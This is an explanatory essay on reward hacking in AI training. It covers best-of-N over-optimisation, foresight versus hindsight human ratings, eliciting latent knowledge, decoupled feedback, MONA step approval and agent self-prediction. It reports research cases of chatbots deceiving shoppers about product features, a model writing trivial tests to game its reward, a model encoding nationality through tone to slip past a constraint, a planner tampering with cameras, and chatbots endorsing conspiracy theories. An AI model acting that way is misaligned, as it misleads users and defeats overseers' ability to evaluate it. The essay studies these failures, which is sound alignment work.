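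Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, using mathematics questions among other tasks. The chosen answer's average score can only rise as the number of candidates grows, but with some graders its accuracy fell when there were many candidates. They also proved that the method can fail this way whenever the grader is imperfect and there are enough candidates. They proposed an alternative that limits how far selection can move the model away from its usual answers, and proved that, with suitable settings, adding candidates doesn't make it worse.

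*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that several ways of selecting answers produce the same pattern, in which true quality first rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues recommend using a sample of answers whose true quality is known to find where selection should stop.

These results support the claim that a stronger search can raise the score and lower the real result, even with far fewer candidates than argmax would consider. They are also relevant to the example of the two boys, because the language model wrote its answers in the usual way, without searching for weaknesses in the grader, and selecting among those answers was enough to lower the real result. So an agent that isn't trying to fool its grader can still get worse results by comparing too many plans, which fits Shah's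 view that both designs need accurate evaluation.

The experiments don't test Turner's reply that an agent with its own values would notice the danger and stop searching, because the researchers decided how many answers to compare. They could also check the answers to mathematics questions and see when accuracy began to fall. An agent choosing a plan it can carry out only once has no such check, so it has to use its experience with other plans to decide when to stop searching.

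## Should AI systems be trained on judgements made before or after the outcome?

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings. Raters compare two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and a program called a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. If two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers the first is

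$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the chatbot to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model is a grader, and it learns the raters' mistakes along with their preferences.

Raters usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it, so their ratings are foresight evaluations. Some researchers argue that raters should see the outcome before they rate the advice. Others think this would be more dangerous, because an AI system's actions can change the people who later judge those actions.

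### The case for judging afterwards

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ratings given straight after a conversation reward a chatbot for raising expectations. Let $s$ be a possible state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after talking to the chatbot, and $U(s,z)$ the average utility she will get if the world is in state $s$ and she acts on $z$. In simplified notation, the foresight value of the conversation is

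$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,U(s,z),$$

where $b(s\mid z)$ is the probability she now gives to $s$. The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with a prediction $p(s)$ that the conversation hasn't influenced:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}=\sum_s p(s)\,U(s,z).$$

The conversation affects both values by influencing what she buys. But a false claim about a television can also raise the foresight value by changing her beliefs. Liang and colleagues use "hindsight value" to mean an estimate of realised value, not a hindsight evaluation.

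Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Buying a suitable television is worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0.

| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Set A has 8K | Buys A, 90% sure that it has 8K | 0.8 | −1 |

Training on foresight ratings favours the false claim, and training on hindsight ratings favours the true one.

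Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. A large language model played customers who each needed a product with one essential feature, and some also wanted the lowest price. The shop offered three products, whose features only the chatbot could see. Customers who bought nothing scored 0, and those who bought a product without the essential feature scored −1. For those who bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

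The researchers trained small chatbots on 10,000 comparisons that the simulated customers made between chatbot conversations. When customers judged immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell. The table gives the final results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B.

| When customers judged the conversations | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
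| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning whether their purchase had the essential feature | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a \$1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although the chatbot had no information about that set's resolution. The chatbot trained on later ratings recommended the \$1,438 set, which did have 8K.

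### Simulating the outcome

Having people follow bad advice and then rate it would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and then discover. The chatbot can't improve the simulated product by exaggerating its features in the conversation. The simulator needn't be very capable. When the researchers used the small chatbot's underlying model as the simulator, customers' average utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when they used the large model.

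But a chatbot can still benefit from the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator gave set A a 60% chance of having 8K, persuading the customer to buy it would seem to be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Training would then favour the false claim, even though the chatbot did not cause the error.

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one of two versions for a shopping task. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

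| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell from the conversation which chatbot was serving them better. Once they knew the outcome, the difference was large.

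These participants were shopping for products to meet requirements the researchers had set, and they learned about any fault immediately. The chatbots were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and were trained using simulated raters. In a separate check, the simulated rater's judgements matched those of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a rater that matched people only 75% of the time would still match them in all ten about 6% of the time.

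Seeing one outcome doesn't protect a customer from every kind of deception. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$770 and \$950, but the chatbot said that only the \$950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so a customer who learned only about that purchase would have no reason to complain. A rater could detect the deception only by learning about the rejected products as well.

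Some consequences also appear too late for the rater to see. Suppose the benefit in each period lies within a range of width $\Delta$, and each period counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. Liang and colleagues show that if the rater sees $n$ periods, the unseen consequences can change a comparison between two chatbots by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{n}\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If each year counts 10% less than the last, a rater who sees one year misses 90% of the total weight, while one who sees ten years misses 35%. The bound on the rater's error therefore shrinks towards zero as the rater waits longer, assuming the rater's preferences stay the same. If an AI system changes those preferences, a longer wait can make the judgement worse.

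### The case for judging beforehand

The opposing argument comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues. In the report's main example, a model learns to predict what cameras will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. The planner could select actions that tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have the information to predict this tampering, but people watching the footage can't see it.

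The problem in the report is how to train the model to reveal such facts, which is difficult because a model rewarded for answers that people accept may learn to give convincing answers instead of true ones. Current methods for guiding models on tasks that people can't check are unreliable. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested old and new methods against three realistic difficulties and found that none reliably handled all three.

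Letting the people affected by a plan judge its result can be a mistake, even if people can learn every relevant fact. In the report's example, an advertisement makes people obsessed with paperclips. People who consider the advertisement beforehand can see what it would do and reject it. But those who have seen it are happy with their obsession and think things have gone well. They aren't lying or missing any facts, so more information wouldn't change their verdict.

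Let $f(a)$ be the predicted outcome of an action $a$, $H_0$ the judgement of people before the action, and $H_a$ the judgement of people whom the action has affected. Training on foresight favours the action with the highest $H_0(f(a))$, and training on hindsight favours the one with the highest $H_a(f(a))$. A system trained on hindsight can therefore raise its score by changing how people judge the outcome, as well as by improving the outcome.

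For example, people today might rate an ordinary future at 60 and a future full of paperclip enthusiasts at 20, while the enthusiasts would rate their own future at 95. An AI system trained on foresight would reject the advertisement that creates the enthusiasts (20 against 60), but one trained on hindsight would favour it (95 against 60).

A system trained on judgements made before the outcome can still learn from experience. In the training method that the report describes, the predictor learns from the actual results of earlier actions. Before the system acts, people judge how good the predicted results would be.

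### How judging beforehand can turn into judging afterwards

The paperclip future is easy to reject because its fault is obvious. A future with unfamiliar technology, customs and beliefs would be much harder to judge. People today might not be able to tell whether its inhabitants were happy because life had improved or because someone had manipulated them. Rating each future by how happy its inhabitants seemed would not solve this problem. People would make the rating before the action, but they would still be relying on the judgement of those affected by it, and the paperclip future would get a high score.

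The same thing can happen through the evidence that today's judges receive. If they read reports by people in the predicted future instead of watching footage of daily life, the reports would already contain those people's opinions of what was good. In the extreme case, the judges would see only a score out of 100 from the future inhabitants and could do little except copy it.

One possible solution is to trust later judges one step at a time. People in 2026 could check whether life in 2027 was going well and whether people then would still be sensible judges. If so, they could let the people of 2027 assess 2028, and so on. Nobody would have to understand a distant future all at once. But small changes could accumulate without anyone noticing. If each year brought a 2% chance of an undetected change that corrupted people's judgement, the chance of at least one such change within 20 years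 would be 33%.

People could also decide in advance which influences to allow, such as conversations with friends, and which to exclude. This is difficult too, because people's values normally develop through contact with other people, some of whom are competing to persuade them.

### A judge whom the system can't influence

The arguments for hindsight and for foresight are both reasons not to use a judge whom the system can influence. In the shop, the outcome corrects what the chatbot led the customer to believe about a product, but in the paperclip case it doesn't correct the advertisement's influence on what people value.

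The common remedy is decoupled feedback, in which someone judges an action that has not affected them. They can judge it before it happens, or after a different action has happened instead. The table compares how different judges would respond to the two examples if they had accurate information about any outcome they saw.

| Judge | False claim about a television | Paperclip advertisement |
|---|---|---|
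| Person affected, before the outcome | Approves | Approves |
| Person affected, after the outcome | Rejects | Approves |
| Unaffected person shown the outcome | Rejects | Rejects |

The unaffected person gets both cases right because they know the outcome and have beliefs and tastes that the action hasn't altered. Simulated hindsight provides only part of this protection. The simulator supplies facts that the chatbot hasn't distorted, but the chatbot may have changed what the rater wants if the rater took part in the conversation.

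Decoupling protects the judge but not the evidence the judge relies on. An unaffected person who watches footage from a tampered camera will still approve of a bad outcome. Developers therefore need both an independent judge and a way to find out what really happened.

### When only the people affected know enough

Sometimes people can only learn what an outcome is like by living through it, which may change how they judge it. Suppose an AI adviser can recommend spending a year in a silent monastery. People who have never done this expect it to be worth 40 to them, while those who have done it rate it at 85. The first group may underrate the year because they haven't experienced it, but the year may also have changed what the second group values.

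The developer could collect ratings from people who went to the monastery before the adviser existed. The adviser hasn't influenced them, so it can't get better ratings by becoming more persuasive. But the monastery may have changed them just as it would change a new visitor. If the whole increase from 40 to 85 came from changed values, training on their ratings would still teach the adviser to recommend the monastery to everyone.

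Evaluators could also ask former visitors only for facts, such as how well they slept and whether they kept their friends, and let someone unaffected weigh them. That would help with practical questions, but "I found peace" is partly a report of an experience and partly a judgement of its worth. Asking people in one possible future to evaluate another has a similar problem, because they may find it as hard to understand as people do today.

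Decoupled feedback can therefore remove the adviser's reason to manipulate its judges, but it does not settle whether the old or new values should count. Philosophers who write about changing tastes disagree about this. A cautious developer could reward the adviser for accurately describing both groups' verdicts, but not for what the user then chooses.

### Approving one step at a time

People may find it easier to judge a single step than a long plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer approve each step according to how useful it seems likely to be. The AI system gets no reward for what happens later. If $r_i$ is the immediate reward for step $i$ and $A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much that step will help later, the two kinds of training maximise

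$$\underbrace{r_i+E[r_{i+1}+r_{i+2}+\cdots]}_{\text{ordinary training}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{r_i+A_i}_{\text{step-by-step approval}}.$$

In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. Another model rewarded it for writing valid and correct tests, but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. The first model also got a reward for each test its code passed.

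With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set whose answers were all the same. It could then pass them with code that didn't solve the problem. With step-by-step approval, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate, high-quality tests. The researchers trained the model ten times with each method and used the same rewards for both.

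Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives a reward of 1 for writing correct tests, whether easy or thorough, and then a reward for its code of 1 on easy tests or 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests by 2 to 1.6. Step-by-step approval gives a reward of 1 for writing either kind, so the model has no incentive to make the tests easier. Farquhar and colleagues designed the task to make cheating possible, and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The experiment therefore shows how the method works, but not how often such cheating would occur in practice.

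The protection can disappear if approval depends on results. In another task, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the score. When approval of the summary depended on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

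Farquhar and colleagues use this result to criticise Liang and colleagues' proposal. They accept that hindsight can reduce flattery or deception in a single answer, but warn that it can reward a plan that misleads people over several steps. Under their own method, a system can still win approval by making one step sound better than it is, as the shopping chatbot did. They recommend combining step-by-step approval with other methods that help people evaluate individual steps.

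Step-by-step approval can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve the move in advance would probably have rejected it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using their method on the systems of the time, whose mistakes they considered easier to detect and correct.

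### Training agents to predict their own success

An AI agent can also make a forecast before it learns the result. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, have an agent predict whether its answer will succeed, fail or be too uncertain to call. A grader then scores the answer. If the agent confidently predicted the wrong result, training gives that attempt more weight:

$$\text{new loss}=(1+\alpha\xi)\times\text{ordinary loss}.$$

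The loss is the quantity that training reduces. $\xi$ is 1 when the prediction was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the extra weight applied when it was wrong. With $\alpha=0.5$, a surprising success or failure counts one and a half times as much as an expected one. The agent gets no separate reward for accurate predictions.

The researchers tested the method on science questions. They compared it with giving extra weight to random attempts or to all failures.

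| Attempts given extra weight | Average accuracy on separate questions | Predicted successes that failed, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Random attempts | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| All failures | 65.1% | 25.0% |
| Wrongly predicted attempts ($\alpha=0.5$) | 65.7% | 20.9% |

The method reduced overconfident failures more than the alternatives did, but it raised accuracy barely more than random weighting did. Much of the reduction may have come from the agent getting more answers right during training. In the science runs that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail, the agent rarely predicted failure. An agent that always predicts success will have fewer overconfident failures whenever it gets more answers right, even if it learns nothing about which answers are likely to be wrong.

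In conversations lasting several turns, the agent's main error was the reverse. It often predicted failure and then succeeded. The new method helped there too, but too much extra weight made the agent predict failure almost every time. In one set of runs with $\alpha=2$, only 2.5% of predicted successes failed, compared with 5.3% under ordinary training. But the agent's predictions were right 84.0% of the time, barely more than the 83.5% under ordinary training.

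Even an agent that perfectly predicted its own scores would be predicting only the grader's judgement. If the grader were a customer who hadn't yet used her television, the agent could correctly predict five stars for a false recommendation. Self-prediction can reveal that an agent is overconfident, but developers still have to choose whose judgement counts as success.

### What users say after acting on advice

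Ratings from real users support the worry about immediate feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations.

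In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Liang and colleagues' argument that people can approve of advice that harms them. But Sharma and colleagues point out that some users may really want to hand decisions over to an AI system, so a high rating isn't always a mistake.

The researchers also found signs that some users had acted on what the chatbot told them. Some had sent messages it wrote for them to partners, relatives or people they were dating. They often regretted it, saying that the words weren't really theirs or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Others had adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of these users still believed the theories.

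The regretful senders resemble the shopping customers, because they learned from experience that the advice was bad. The believers are closer to the people who saw the paperclip advertisement, although their beliefs had changed rather than their tastes. They interpreted what happened next using the ideas the chatbot had encouraged, so waiting for the outcome didn't correct their beliefs.

Signs of harmful action appeared in about 0.018% of conversations, and signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. These figures are probably too low, because the method detects only what users mention in the same conversation, and someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot. The users' remarks also come from different people in different situations, so they can't show how much any one person's opinion changed.

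A developer could test this by asking the same users to rate advice immediately and again a few weeks after acting on it. If the pattern in these conversations is typical, the later ratings would reveal many of the regretted messages but few of the false beliefs. To detect the false beliefs, the developer would also need someone outside the conversation to check whether the chatbot's claims were true.
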